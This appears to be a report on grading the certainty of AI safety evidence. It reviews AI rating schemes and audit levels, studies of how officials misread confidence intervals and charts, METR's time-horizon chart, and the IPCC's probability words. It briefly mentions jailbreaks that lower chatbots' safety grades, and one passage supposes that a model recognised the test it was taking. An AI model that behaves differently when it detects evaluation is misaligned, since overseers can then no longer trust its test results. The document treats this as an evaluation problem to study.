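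Britain's House of Commons business committee has asked to see the evidence. On 4 December 2026, White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on the company's behalf but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day under the same title, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. This request is close to what Barrett and colleagues recommend, which is that developers state that restricted evidence exists, explain its role in the argument and, where possible, show it to trusted reviewers. The MPs would need technical advisers to make much use of it. If those advisers read the withheld pages and independently agreed with METR, a rater would have good reason to raise the grade for the claim that AI is the main cause, even though the public still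 could not see the evidence.

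## Rating schemes already used for AI

Several organisations already publish grades for AI systems or the companies that make them, and researchers have proposed more. A GRADE rating always describes how sure one may be of a stated claim, but the AI schemes differ in what they rate, such as how often a chatbot gives harmful answers, how a company behaves, or how much an outside tester could see. Readers can easily mistake a good grade for one of these for a good grade for another.

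### A safety grade for chatbots

AILuminate comes closest to a consumer label. It gives a system a single overall grade, intended for non-technical people who have to decide whether to buy, release or permit it (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025, *AILUMINATE*). MLCommons, the nonprofit that runs it, tests a chatbot with prompts in 12 hazard categories, from violent crime to specialist advice. A group of language models marks whether each reply violates the standard, and people check a small sample. The score is the percentage of replies that violate the standard.

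MLCommons then divides that score by the score of a reference system. To set the reference score, it takes the two best-scoring models among those that are fairly small and have relatively open weights, and uses the worse of their two scores. A chatbot is rated Very Good if its violation rate is at most half the reference rate, Good if it is up to 1.5 times that rate, Fair if it is up to three times, and Poor if it is higher. Only Excellent has an absolute requirement, a violation rate of 0.1% or less.

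The grade is relative to the reference, so it can change even when the chatbot does not. Suppose, using invented figures, that the reference violates the standard in 2% of replies and a chatbot does so in 0.9%. The ratio of the chatbot's rate to the reference's is 0.45, so the chatbot is graded Very Good. If the reference later improves to 0.5%, the ratio becomes 1.8 and the same chatbot is graded Fair. A buyer cannot tell from either grade whether nine violations per thousand hazardous prompts are acceptable.

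The main objection is that the automatic marking is unreliable. Three people labelled each sampled reply used to train the marking models, and the majority decided. Ghosh and colleagues still found that marking errors were the largest source of uncertainty they observed, and the error band for one chatbot can span several grades. They designed the marking to miss few harmful replies, so it wrongly flags many harmless ones. They answer that the same bias affects the reference system, so it has little effect on the grades.

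That answer is only partly right, because a shared error of this kind pushes every product towards the middle grades, making bad ones look better and good ones look worse. Suppose the marking wrongly flags 3% of harmless replies, and the true violation rate is 1% for the reference and 4% for a product. The true ratio is 4, which is Poor, but the measured rates are about 4% and 6.9%, a ratio of 1.7, which is Fair.

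The grade also covers only ordinary use, because the prompts do not imitate a skilled attacker. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* reports that 35 of 39 text models received lower safety grades when testers used jailbreaks, which are prompts written to bypass a model's safeguards. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports that several leading models had earned grades of Good or Very Good in ordinary use, but every model tested did worse under attack. A company that cites its ordinary-use grade as evidence about deliberate misuse is therefore relying on the wrong test.

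### Letter grades for companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on 37 indicators in six domains, including risk assessment, governance and information sharing. Seven outside experts graded the domains within their expertise and decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades within each domain, then averaged the domain scores. In July 2026 Anthropic came first with 2.66, on a scale where an A is worth 4 and an F is worth 0.

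The letter grades depend on how the institute rounds scores. Its table gives Anthropic a C+ (worth 2.3) for a score of 2.66, which is closer to a B− (worth 2.7). The other overall grades in the table are also consistent with always rounding down. Rounding to the nearest letter would raise Anthropic to a B− and OpenAI from a C to a C+, and would leave one company with an F instead of three. The institute's text gives OpenAI a C+ for its score of 2.28, but the table gives it a C for the same score.

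Nobody outside the project can check how much the experts agreed, because their individual grades are confidential. A domain grade of C could mean that everyone chose C or that some chose A and others chose F.

Critics can also object that the Index does not separate secrecy from bad practice. Most of the evidence is public, and only five of the nine companies returned the Future of Life Institute's survey. The institute concedes that it often cannot distinguish poor transparency from poor safety work, and says it chose indicators on which it could find meaningful differences. That is a fair defence of a grade for public accountability, since a company that discloses nothing gives outsiders little reason to trust it, but a weaker defence of a grade for safety. Two of the indicators, for example, are whether a company answered the survey and whether it endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence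 until there is scientific consensus that it is safe.

Readers may still take the ranking as a verdict on safety. Krishan's (2026) newsletter about the Index, *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, opens by calling Anthropic "the safest AI company in the world". The institute had given Anthropic the best of nine poor grades for its practices and written that even the strongest companies were far from adequate.

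*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) covers only the written policies in which companies explain how they will manage catastrophic risks. Graders give each policy a letter from A to F on seven criteria. Two concern whether the policy would work (credibility and robustness), three concern whether the company will follow it (feasibility, compliance and empowerment of staff), and two concern whether outsiders can check (transparency and external scrutiny). The rubric is a proposal illustrated with hypothetical policies, so the paper has no data on how well graders agree. It warns that graders may be inconsistent and may struggle to tell the middle grades apart, and it suggests a form of structured elicitation as one remedy.

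The rubric also advises against a single overall grade. A policy with an F for credibility and robustness and an A for everything else would deserve no praise, but its plain average on the Index's scale would be 20/7, or about 2.86, higher than any company's score in the Index. Readers may average the letters anyway, so the rubric suggests that graders might publish their own formula, perhaps one that multiplies the parts so that high scores on some cannot hide a very low score on another.

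### Grades for reports and reported scores

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) lists what a developer should disclose about benchmarks of chemical and biological abilities. The standard explicitly covers the reporting and not the quality of the test, so a fully reported test can still be a poor one. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts in government, companies, universities and civil society. Reviewers check a report against more than 20 items. Some are basic, such as the number of questions, the exact model version and the safeguards in use. Others would help anyone rating certainty, including how well human graders agreed and which results would have led the developer to the opposite conclusion. If Anthropic had published that last item for its biology tests, Mowshowitz would have known what number crossed the threshold.

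One objection is that full disclosure could help attackers. McCaslin and colleagues would let developers withhold sensitive details from the public if they share those details with an independent body, such as a government institute, and publish a statement from that body. Another objection is that companies may treat a complete report as proof of a good evaluation. No checklist can prevent that, but a rater needs the details in a complete report to judge risk of bias or indirectness.

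*Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. Its software shows whether the developer disclosed the settings needed to repeat a result, how complete the documentation is, whether the developer or an outsider produced the result, and whether it is comparable with other results. The scheme does not combine these into a grade.

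At least one basic setting was missing for 96.5% of the results. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their figures differed by more than the team's 5% threshold in about half the cases. The team's two human coders agreed very closely (kappa of 0.87 to 0.90) when sorting recommendations from earlier papers, but that agreement does not show that the four signals identify trustworthy results.

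The cards do not give officials a verdict. The EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards for Policymakers* says that they show how auditable a claim is and cannot replace the audit. It also warns that a missing result is not evidence of safety. This matters because the site shows what percentage of a model's record is documented, which a hurried reader could mistake for a safety score.

### Access and assurance

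Outside testers can miss a problem if they have too little time or cannot examine the model closely. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) proposes three levels of access. At AL1, testers can only query the model and read its output, and they receive little background information. At AL2, they see some of its internal workings and receive substantial information. At AL3, they can examine all of its internals, retrain it and read comprehensive documentation. Testing time also ranges from less than a week to more than 20 business days. Charnock and colleagues match the levels to the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for "appropriate" access but does not define it in practical terms.

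Companies may object that outsiders could leak trade secrets and take up staff time. Charnock and colleagues reply that other industries manage these problems with confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts and a designated contact person, though some technical tools for protecting secrets are not yet efficient enough for large models.

The level matters mainly when testers find nothing. If a team with minimal access finds working attack instructions, its low level hardly weakens the finding. But suppose, using invented figures, that a team would miss a dangerous ability 60% of the time at AL1 and 20% of the time at AL3. At AL1, a null result is about 1.7 times as probable if the ability is absent as if it is present, and at AL3 it is 5 times as probable. The levels describe only what testers were allowed to do, so a careless team with full access may still miss a lot.

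Audit assurance levels come closer to what GRADE measures. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels, each describing how confident auditors can be in their conclusions about a company.

| Level | What the auditors do | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Test one system for a few weeks, relying heavily on the company's statements | Undisclosed systems, concealment, gaps between documents and practice |
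| AAL-2, moderate | Spend months repeating company tests, reading internal records and interviewing staff | Problems in areas they did not sample, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Monitor the company for years with full access to its models | Extremely sophisticated deception, compromised hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Verify continuously, using several independent teams and unannounced inspections | Evasion methods that nobody has yet thought of |

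An auditor could in principle reach "high assurance" that a company's safeguards are very poor. The phrase sounds like praise for the safeguards, so a lawyer who quotes the assurance level should always quote the auditor's conclusion with it.

An audit gets a single level, whereas GRADE rates each outcome separately. The audit level depends mostly on time, access and methods, while GRADE raters also ask whether the results are precise, consistent and direct. A three-year audit could still base one of its conclusions on very few observations.

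The practical objection is cost, which the paper roughly estimates at $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2 and several million dollars a year for the higher levels. In January 2026, it described AAL-3 as very difficult and AAL-4 as infeasible. Its answer to the objection is that auditors can use the lower levels where a mistake would do less harm, and it recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI.

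### Recording evidence separately

*AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) grades the engineering of one released version of an AI agent from 0 to 7 stripes. Language models rate 40 capabilities from 0 to 3, such as whether the agent is prevented from running without limit. They also record the strength of the evidence for each capability, from documentation (weakest) to independent testing (strongest). Fixed rules convert the ratings and evidence strengths into stripes, and an agent cannot earn more than two stripes unless someone has demonstrated its safety behaviours in actual runs.

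The separate record lets a reader distinguish a safeguard that the developer only describes from one that a tester has seen working. But the headline number combines the two, so an agent with one stripe may be badly built, or well built but poorly documented.

Naik and colleagues, unusually, published data on repeatability. They applied the scheme to 30 public agents, using only code and documentation. Seventeen earned one stripe, one earned two, and 12 received no level because the models had not seen the necessary files. When the models rated the same evidence again, 27 of 30 outcomes were the same. When the team changed which evidence the models saw, only 11 of 22 outcomes were the same. The choice of files therefore affected the result much more than the rating step did.

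The models all came from one family, so their agreement may partly reflect shared mistakes. The team also revised its rules after seeing the first results and has not yet validated the levels. When files are missing, the team reports an undetermined level with a range instead of guessing. That seems a good rule for any AI rating, because a low grade and missing evidence require different responses.

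### What each grade describes

| Scheme | Subject of the grade | Scale | What a good grade does not rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate | System | Poor to Excellent | Harmful replies to a skilled attacker |
| AI Safety Index | Company | F to A+ | A dangerous model |
| *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* | Company's written policy | F to A on seven criteria | A dangerous model |
| STREAM | Report | Checklist | A well-described but irrelevant test |
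| Evaluation Cards | Report of a score | Four separate signals | A repeatable but irrelevant score |
| Access levels | Access | AL1 to AL3 | A careless test |
| Audit assurance levels | Certainty of an audit's conclusions | AAL-1 to AAL-4 | A conclusion that safeguards are poor |
| AgentStripes | System, limited by the evidence | 0 to 7 stripes | Failures in situations nobody tested |

Only the audit levels mainly rate certainty, and they assign it to an audit instead of to each claim. The five categories in the review of DeepMind's safety case apply to stated claims, but they rate the strength of the support for those claims, not certainty.

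*The AI Evaluability Gap* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) proposes rating confidence that a decision is justified. In its example, two hospitals use the same diagnostic model and both find it 94% accurate. One introduced the model through a randomised rollout and logged every time a doctor overruled it, while the other has only the accuracy figure. Only the first hospital can defend its decision with high confidence. The scheme clearly separates performance from evidence, but it merges certainty with action, which GRADE keeps apart, and the paper does not prescribe a way to calculate the rating.

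A study can score well on several of these scales and still be weak evidence for the claim at issue. The Active Site trial, for example, was well run and openly reported, but it provides only very low certainty that late-2026 models do not materially help novice attackers.

### Lessons from a policy tool

*Five lessons from building evidence-strength scoring into an AI policy tool* describes how Nesta, a British research foundation, tried to rate evidence automatically in Policy Atlas, a tool that finds and summarises research for policymakers. At first, a language model gave each document up to five stars. The ratings were inconsistent across different kinds of document, and users could not tell how the model had reached them.

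Nesta replaced the single judgement with separate steps. A model now classifies each document, for example as a systematic review, a trial or expert opinion. Fixed rules convert the category into a score and deduct points from causal studies with small samples. Users see the category, the model's explanation and the score, so they can disagree with a particular step. They need the explanations because the best model chose the right category for only 76.7% of 90 documents that people had labelled.

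The new method is still crude. The model reads only the title and abstract, so it will miss many of the flaws that lead a GRADE rater to lower a rating. The same rules, if applied to AI, would give METR's second trial with programmers a high score because it was randomised, even though people and tasks were missing from it.

Nesta keeps low-scoring evidence such as interviews visible, because a policymaker may need it to understand how people experience a service. It also asks whether different policy areas need different rankings. In AI, the ranking would have to change with the claim. Incident reports would rank near the top as evidence of what an agent can do, but near the bottom as evidence of how often it does it.

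## How experts and officials misread intervals and charts

Officials who read a safety evaluation often see its charts before any rating. A typical chart shows an average with a confidence interval, which indicates how precisely the study estimated that average. Even trained readers often mistake the interval for a measure of how much individual people, tasks or runs differ.

In an invented example, experts mark novices' plans out of 100. Novices with only the internet average 50, and novices with an AI model average 54. The standard deviation, or how widely individual scores spread around the average, is 15 in both groups. The standard error measures uncertainty about the average, called inferential uncertainty. It equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of people in the group. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the average.

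A 95% prediction interval is a range that should contain about 95% of individual results. If results follow a bell curve, it extends about 1.96 standard deviations on either side of the average. It shows how much individual results vary, which a larger sample does not reduce. The table gives both intervals for the group with AI.

| Novices in the group | Standard error | Confidence interval for the average | Prediction interval for one novice |
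|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 3 | 48.1 to 59.9 | 24.6 to 83.4 |
| 100 | 1.5 | 51.1 to 56.9 | 24.6 to 83.4 |
| 2,500 | 0.3 | 53.4 to 54.6 | 24.6 to 83.4 |

With 2,500 people in each group, there would be no serious doubt that the model raises novices' average score. But a randomly chosen novice with the model would outscore a randomly chosen novice without it only 57% of the time.

Variation in outcomes can also make a small effect more worrying. If only plans that score 90 or more are dangerous, about 0.4% of novices would write one without AI and 0.8% with it. A 4-point rise in the average therefore doubles the number of dangerous plans, and a reader could not tell this from even a very narrow confidence interval.

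### Charts that make an effect look larger

In *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects*, Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman (2020) tested how the choice of interval affects readers. They asked 2,351 people online to imagine a contest in which whoever slides a boulder farther wins 250 "Ice Dollars". An ordinary boulder slid 100 metres on average, and a special boulder that participants could rent slid 104 metres on average. The standard deviation was 15.3 metres for both.

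All the charts came from the same 1,000 slides of each boulder. Some participants saw confidence intervals, which were about 2 metres long and clearly separate. Others saw prediction intervals, which were about 60 metres long and overlapped almost completely. The special boulder would beat an ordinary one 57% of the time, so renting it was worth 17.5 Ice Dollars to someone who cared only about expected winnings.

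| Chart and caption showed | Average estimate of the chance of winning | Average price offered |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence intervals | 86% | 80 |
| Prediction intervals | 67% | 50 |

Both groups were too optimistic, but those who saw confidence intervals were much more so. Describing both kinds of interval in the caption helped only a little. With that caption, people shown confidence intervals offered 72, compared with 54 for the others.

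A second experiment, with 1,830 people in the analysis, tested two other displays. Drawing the confidence intervals on a wider axis, so that they looked smaller, reduced the average offer from 88 to 70. An animation that showed individual slides one after another reduced it to 49, about the same as prediction intervals did (52). Some participants instead saw a much better boulder, which would win 76% of the time. With confidence intervals, people rated its chances only 3 percentage points higher than those of the weaker boulder, partly because many rated the weaker one almost certain to win. With prediction intervals or animations, the difference was 10 points.

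*An illusion of predictability in scientific results* (Zhang, Heck and colleagues, 2023) reports three randomised experiments with medical professionals, professional data scientists and university faculty. Participants saw the same findings drawn with inferential uncertainty, outcome variability or both. They could greatly overestimate treatment effects when the chart showed only inferential uncertainty. Showing both gave them a more accurate idea of the results and, on average, left their other impressions unchanged. The simplest way to show both is to plot the individual data points alongside the average and its interval. In a system card, that could mean one dot for each participant in an uplift trial.

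Hiding variation can also affect how people explain differences between groups. *Dispersion vs Disparity*, a 2022 study of charts about social groups, found that showing the spread of outcomes within each group made viewers less likely to attribute those differences to the people in the groups.

One objection to the boulder experiments is that the chance of winning is a poor measure of whether a treatment works. If the model in the first example added 4 points to every novice's score, it would help everyone, yet a novice with AI would still outscore a novice without it only 57% of the time. An official responsible for millions of people may also care mainly about the average, and a confidence interval is the right thing to show that official. *Visualizing Uncertainty to Promote Clinicians' Understanding of Measurement Error* notes that how well a display works depends heavily on the kind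 of uncertainty and the judgement the reader has to make.

### Error bars and overlap

An error bar, the line on either side of an average in a chart, can show several different quantities. Hofman and colleagues cite a survey of articles published in *Nature Methods* in 2012, in which 49% of error bars showed standard errors, 42% showed standard deviations and 5% had no explanation. For the 100 novices above, the bar would extend 1.5 points if it showed the standard error and 15 points if it showed the standard deviation, so a reader who mistook one for the other would be wrong by a factor of ten.

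Belia, Fidler and colleagues (2005), in *Researchers misunderstand confidence intervals and standard error bars*, invited researchers who had published in psychology, neuroscience and medicine journals to adjust a chart until two averages were just significantly different. By the usual convention, a difference is statistically significant if one at least that large would occur less than 5% of the time when there was no true difference. The 473 responses suggested that many leading researchers had severe misconceptions. They did not adequately distinguish confidence intervals from standard error bars, or recognise that it matters whether the two averages come from different people or the same people measured twice.

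If the averages of two separate groups each have a standard error of s, the difference between them has a standard error of √2 × s, or about 1.41s. The difference is significant once it exceeds 1.96 × 1.41s, or about 2.8s. The two 95% confidence intervals stop overlapping only when the averages are 3.9s apart, so they can overlap noticeably even when the difference is significant. Standard error bars stop overlapping at 2s, so a small gap between them does not establish a significant difference.

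AI models being compared usually take the same test. Suppose model A solves 60 of 100 tasks and model B solves 50. Their separate intervals overlap, running from about 50% to 70% for A and from 40% to 60% for B. If they had attempted different tasks, the interval for the difference would run from about −4 to 24 percentage points, so A might not be better. But if A solved the same 50 tasks as B and ten more, the interval for the difference would run from about 4 to 16 points. An official who wants to know which model is ahead should therefore ask for the interval around the difference.

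Replacing error bars with another kind of chart does not necessarily help. *Variable Biases* asked scientists to judge significance from bar charts with error bars and four alternatives: dot, box, violin and density plots. The scientists made the familiar mistakes but still did best overall with the bar charts. This finding is compatible with the boulder experiments, which involved predicting an individual result rather than judging whether two averages differ.

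### What researchers believe about confidence intervals

*Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, November 2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants. It left out studies of laypeople, so the participants were students, researchers, teachers and professionals such as doctors. Misunderstandings were common in every group, and more experienced people did not consistently do better. The questions and populations varied so much that the reviewers did not calculate an overall error rate.

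The best-known survey in the review is by Hoekstra and colleagues (2014). They told 562 Dutch students and researchers that a professor had reported a 95% confidence interval for an average, running from 0.1 to 0.4. The participants then judged six statements as true or false. One was that there was a 95% probability that the true average lay in that range. Another was that the true average would fall in that range 95% of the time if the professor kept repeating the experiment. All six were false by the strict definition, but only about 2% of participants rejected them all, and experience made almost no difference.

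García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana (2016), in *The Interpretation of Scholars' Interpretations of Confidence Intervals*, argue that the questionnaire was unfair because it contained no correct statements and did not let people answer "I don't know". Anyone who guessed was likely to be counted as holding a false belief. This objection is especially strong for the 2% figure, because someone who tossed a coin for each answer would reject all six statements 1.6% of the time (1 in 64).

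García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana repeated the survey with two extra statements that they considered correct. First-year students, who had not yet learned about confidence intervals, endorsed the correct and incorrect statements equally often. Master's students endorsed the correct ones more often, and the gap grew when the analysis excluded answers they would have preferred not to give. This suggests some of them knew more than the original survey could detect. But Lytsy and colleagues note that other researchers dispute one of the added statements, because it also attaches a 95% probability to a particular interval.

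Another pair of critics, Miller and Ulrich, argued that some of the six statements are true in an ordinary sense of "probability". Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015), in *Continued misinterpretation of confidence intervals*, replied that the problem is not just one of wording. In their example, a sample of ten people has an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.21, which gives an interval of 0.1 to 0.4. If a reliable source then reveals that the true standard deviation is 0.15, the interval is unusually wide because the sample overstated the variation. Among intervals that are too wide by this much, 99.8% contain the true average. The same interval therefore belongs to one group that is right 95% of the time and another that is right 99.8% of the time, and the definition of a confidence interval does not determine which figure to use.

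Morey and colleagues make the stronger case about the definition, but an official with no other relevant information will seldom make a worse decision by reading "95% confidence" as "95% probability". The mistake becomes dangerous when the official knows something that the interval does not take into account, for example that the model probably recognised the test. The official should then be less than 95% sure that the interval contains the model's true rate of misbehaviour in ordinary use.

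Other misreadings are wrong under any philosophy of probability. Lytsy and colleagues describe studies in which researchers expected about 95% of repeat experiments to produce an average inside the original confidence interval. The correct figure is about 83%, because the original average and the new one both vary by chance. The standard error of their difference is 1.41 times that of either average, so the interval extends only 1.39 (1.96/1.41) of these larger standard errors in each direction, which covers 83.4% of a bell curve.

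Test writers also make mistakes. Lytsy and colleagues found several questionnaires with unclear or wrong answer keys. One marked as correct the statement that there was a 95% likelihood that the true value lay within the reported interval, although Hoekstra's survey counted essentially the same statement as false.

### Intervals that cross a line

Many readers check only whether an interval includes zero, and conclude that there is no effect if it does and a real one if it doesn't. Their confidence in the effect therefore drops suddenly once the interval reaches zero, which researchers call the cliff effect. In METR's second trial, the interval for the returning programmers ran from 38% less time with AI to 9% more. A reader who summarised this as "no effect" would be ignoring that most of the interval represents a saving.

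The same habit can make two similar studies appear to conflict. Suppose one finds a benefit of 10 points (interval 1 to 19) and another finds a benefit of 8 (interval −2 to 18). Only the first is statistically significant, but the results differ by 2 points, and the interval for that difference runs from about −11 to 15. The studies give no reason to think the true effects differ.

Lytsy and colleagues report mixed results on whether confidence intervals reduce such errors. In one set of studies, 39% of students took a non-significant result to mean "no effect" when they saw a significance test, compared with 13% when they saw a confidence interval. In another study, published researchers compared two similar results. Among researchers who saw the results as intervals, 94.7% of those who did not mention significance correctly judged the results to be similar, compared with 40% of those who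 mentioned it. Some of that gap may exist because people who understand statistics better are less likely to rely on significance. In a study of 66 PhD students, intervals reduced errors overall but produced the cliff effect more often than significance tests did.

Changing how the interval is drawn may help. *Can visualization alleviate dichotomous thinking?* (2020) tested several designs on researchers with statistical training and found that their confidence dropped less abruptly when visual detail was added to the plain line.

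The confidence level of an interval also affects people's decisions. *Mixed Uncertainty in One View* (Fygenson, Padilla and Matzen, 2026) describes earlier experiments in which people played the operator of an electricity grid. They had to switch off a circuit if they thought that wind might exceed a safety limit and start a fire. They were more cautious when shown a 95% interval than when shown a 50% interval for the same forecast.

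This would make sense if the players switched off the circuit whenever the interval crossed the limit. The top of a 50% interval crosses the limit when the chance of dangerous wind exceeds 25%, compared with 2.5% for a 95% interval. In the new experiments, the bonus payments made switching off worthwhile once the chance exceeded 35%, so someone who used this rule with a 95% interval would have switched off far too often. When officials check only whether an interval crosses a threshold, the chart's designer determines how much risk they accept by choosing which interval to show.

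Fygenson and colleagues also tested what happens when a forecast includes the forecasters' own confidence, which can reflect doubts that the interval leaves out. Across three experiments with 923 members of the public, statements of low or high confidence changed people's decisions, and several versions that used icons, colour or blur had similar effects. This suggests that readers would not simply ignore a GRADE rating printed beside an interval. The experiments do not show that the extra information improved decisions. Rewards depended on outcomes that matched the plotted forecast, so the experiments could not test whether people gave the confidence statements the right weight.

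### How officials respond to precision

A precise study should change an official's mind more than an imprecise one. Suppose an official expects an AI model to raise novices' success rate by 2 percentage points, with an uncertainty (standard deviation) of 3 points, and a trial then finds a rise of 8 points. If the official's beliefs and the trial's errors both follow bell curves, Bayes' theorem gives the trial a weight of 3²/(3² + s²), where s is the trial's standard error.

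| Trial's standard error | Trial's 95% interval | Weight on the trial | Official's new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 to 10 | 90% | 7.4 |
| 3 | 2 to 14 | 50% | 5 |
| 6 | −4 to 20 | 20% | 3.2 |

An official who looked only at the 8 would make the same adjustment in all three cases. The economists Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville found a similar tendency in experiments with policymakers recruited at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops. The participants estimated the effect of a development programme, saw results from an evaluation and then revised their estimates. They paid too little attention to the width of the confidence interval, which Vivalt and Coville call variance neglect. They also responded more strongly to better-than-expected results than to worse-than-expected ones. If AI regulators do the same, a reassuring result from a small test could influence them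 far more than it should.

Officials pay some attention to precision. In an experiment, Jonas Hjort and colleagues found that Brazilian mayors and other municipal officials valued studies with larger samples more highly. Perhaps the number of participants is easier to use than the width of an interval. An evaluator should report both, because a large sample can still produce a wide interval if very few people succeed, as in the Active Site trial.

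Staff who plan around a forecast can have trouble finding the uncertainty on a chart. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) tested a forecasting tool with nurses and shift planners. The chart showed prediction intervals as a shaded band, which was widest on the most uncertain days. Many participants instead picked the days where the band was highest or lowest as the most uncertain, even after reading a note explaining the chart. Some who understood the band could not tell what they should do differently. A written list of the most uncertain days, with a suggested number of reserve staff for each, might have been more useful than a better explanation of the chart.

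### METR's time-horizon chart

METR's chart of AI "time horizons" is easy to misread in several of these ways at once. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, at which the model succeeds half the time. In December 2025, METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. That estimate is now out of date, because METR revised it in early 2026 and Anthropic has since released much more capable models. The chart attracted much attention, and one of its main authors, writing for METR in January 2026, listed the ways people were misreading it.

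Some readers thought the estimate was far more precise than it was. The upper end of the interval is 11 times the lower end, and the author had no idea whether the true figure was nearer 3.5 hours or 6.5. METR calculated the interval by repeatedly resampling its tasks, much as Anthropic resampled benchmarks for its capability index. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise because the models' results on the tasks are correlated. Even so, the author saw little point in asking whether a new model was 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

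A manager could not decide which jobs to give the model from its horizon alone, even if the horizon were known exactly. If METR had tested an unlimited number of similar tasks and the horizon had been exactly 4 hours 49 minutes, Opus 4.5 would still have failed half the tasks of that length. Some work is worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time. Doubling the horizon also does not double the amount of work that companies can automate, because the remaining failures may be more complicated and take people longer to fix.

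The horizon measures how much human work a model can replace, but its name also misleads people into thinking it measures how long a model can work by itself. When a model succeeds, it usually finishes much faster than a person would. The horizon also depends on the kind of work. METR's tasks were mostly in software and research, and a follow-up found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involved operating a computer by sight.

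The author was more confident in the long-run trend, in which horizons doubled every six or seven months. The chart covers models with horizons ranging from seconds to hours, so a twofold error for one model hardly changes the slope. A lawyer could therefore have cited the chart in early 2026 as good evidence that AI was improving quickly at this kind of task, but not as evidence that Opus 4.5 could reliably do half a day's work.

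The chart is even less informative for uses where a single failure would be serious. The author estimated that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task length, and that fewer than 1% of those tasks could contain errors. The original study had only about 170 tasks across all lengths.

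## How readers understand words, labels and grades

An evaluator who fears that officials will misread an interval could instead write that a model is "unlikely" to help an attacker, or grade the evidence. *Verbal probabilities* notes that many organisations prefer to report uncertainty in words because numbers can suggest too much precision. But readers attach very different meanings to the same word, and few would think to ask what "likely" means, though they may ask for help with a confusing chart.

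### The climate panel's probability words

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for the world's governments, gives each of its probability words an official range. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, asked 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community to read 13 sentences based on the panel's 2007 report and estimate the probability that the report's authors had in mind. Some volunteers saw only the words, some could also open a table of the official ranges, and others saw a range printed beside each word.

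When no range appeared beside the word, 53% of estimates fell outside the official range, usually because participants gave numbers too close to 50%. A quarter of participants interpreted "very likely" as less than 70%, although it officially means more than 90%. Of those who saw no range, 64% also put at least some of the words in the wrong order. Participants' attitudes to climate change did not consistently explain these differences.

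*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises a larger study from 2014, with almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages. One group had the official definitions only in a separate table, while the other saw them beside the words they defined.

| Word and official range | Median estimate, no range beside word (2009) | Median estimate, range beside word (2009) | Estimates in official range, separate table (2014) | Estimates in official range, range beside word (2014) |
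|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely (over 90%) | 86% | 90% | 19% | 37% |
| Likely (over 66%) | 67% | 70% | 38% | 48% |
| Unlikely (under 33%) | 33% | 24% | 37% | 43% |
| Very unlikely (under 10%) | 33% | 17% | 16% | 32% |

Printing the range beside the word helped. In the 2009 study, it cut the share of estimates outside the official range from 53% to 41%, and in the 2014 study, it raised the average share inside the range from 27% to 40%. But most readers in the 2014 study did not give "very likely" a value in its range, even when "greater than 90%" was printed beside it.

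The 2009 results for "unlikely" and "very unlikely" may exaggerate the problem. The team reworded some sentences to include these words, and three of the six contained a double negative, such as a claim that heat waves were very unlikely not to become more frequent. Double negatives do not explain the results for "very likely".

N. H. Ravindranath, who helped draft an IPCC summary for policymakers, saw no reason to change the system. According to Verma, Howgego and Padma, he argued that policymakers from 195 countries had understood the terms and raised no serious objection. His point has some merit, because the experiments tested the public, not government delegates. But people who misunderstand a word seldom object to it, because they assume everyone else understands it as they do. Budescu and colleagues call this an "illusion of communication".

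Another remedy is to change the definitions to match ordinary usage. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2017) derived new ranges from readers' own use of the words. In Australian and British samples, about 40% of estimates fell within the new ranges, compared with 26% for the official ones. Some of that gain is automatic because the new ranges for the extreme words are wider, which also makes them less informative.

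Official definitions differ between organisations too. According to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, "likely" means 66% to 90% at the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), 66% to 100% at the IPCC and 60% to 90% at NATO. GRADE uses "likely" to signal moderate certainty, without attaching a probability. A lawyer who reads "likely" in an AI evaluation therefore needs to know which definition, if any, the evaluator used.

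### Likelihood and confidence

The IPCC has a separate scale for confidence. Likelihood is the probability of an outcome, while confidence reflects the quality of the evidence and how much experts agree. A sentence can contain both. *Imprecise Uncertain Reasoning* quotes an American government report that calls an increase in extremely hot weather "virtually certain" and adds "high confidence" in brackets.

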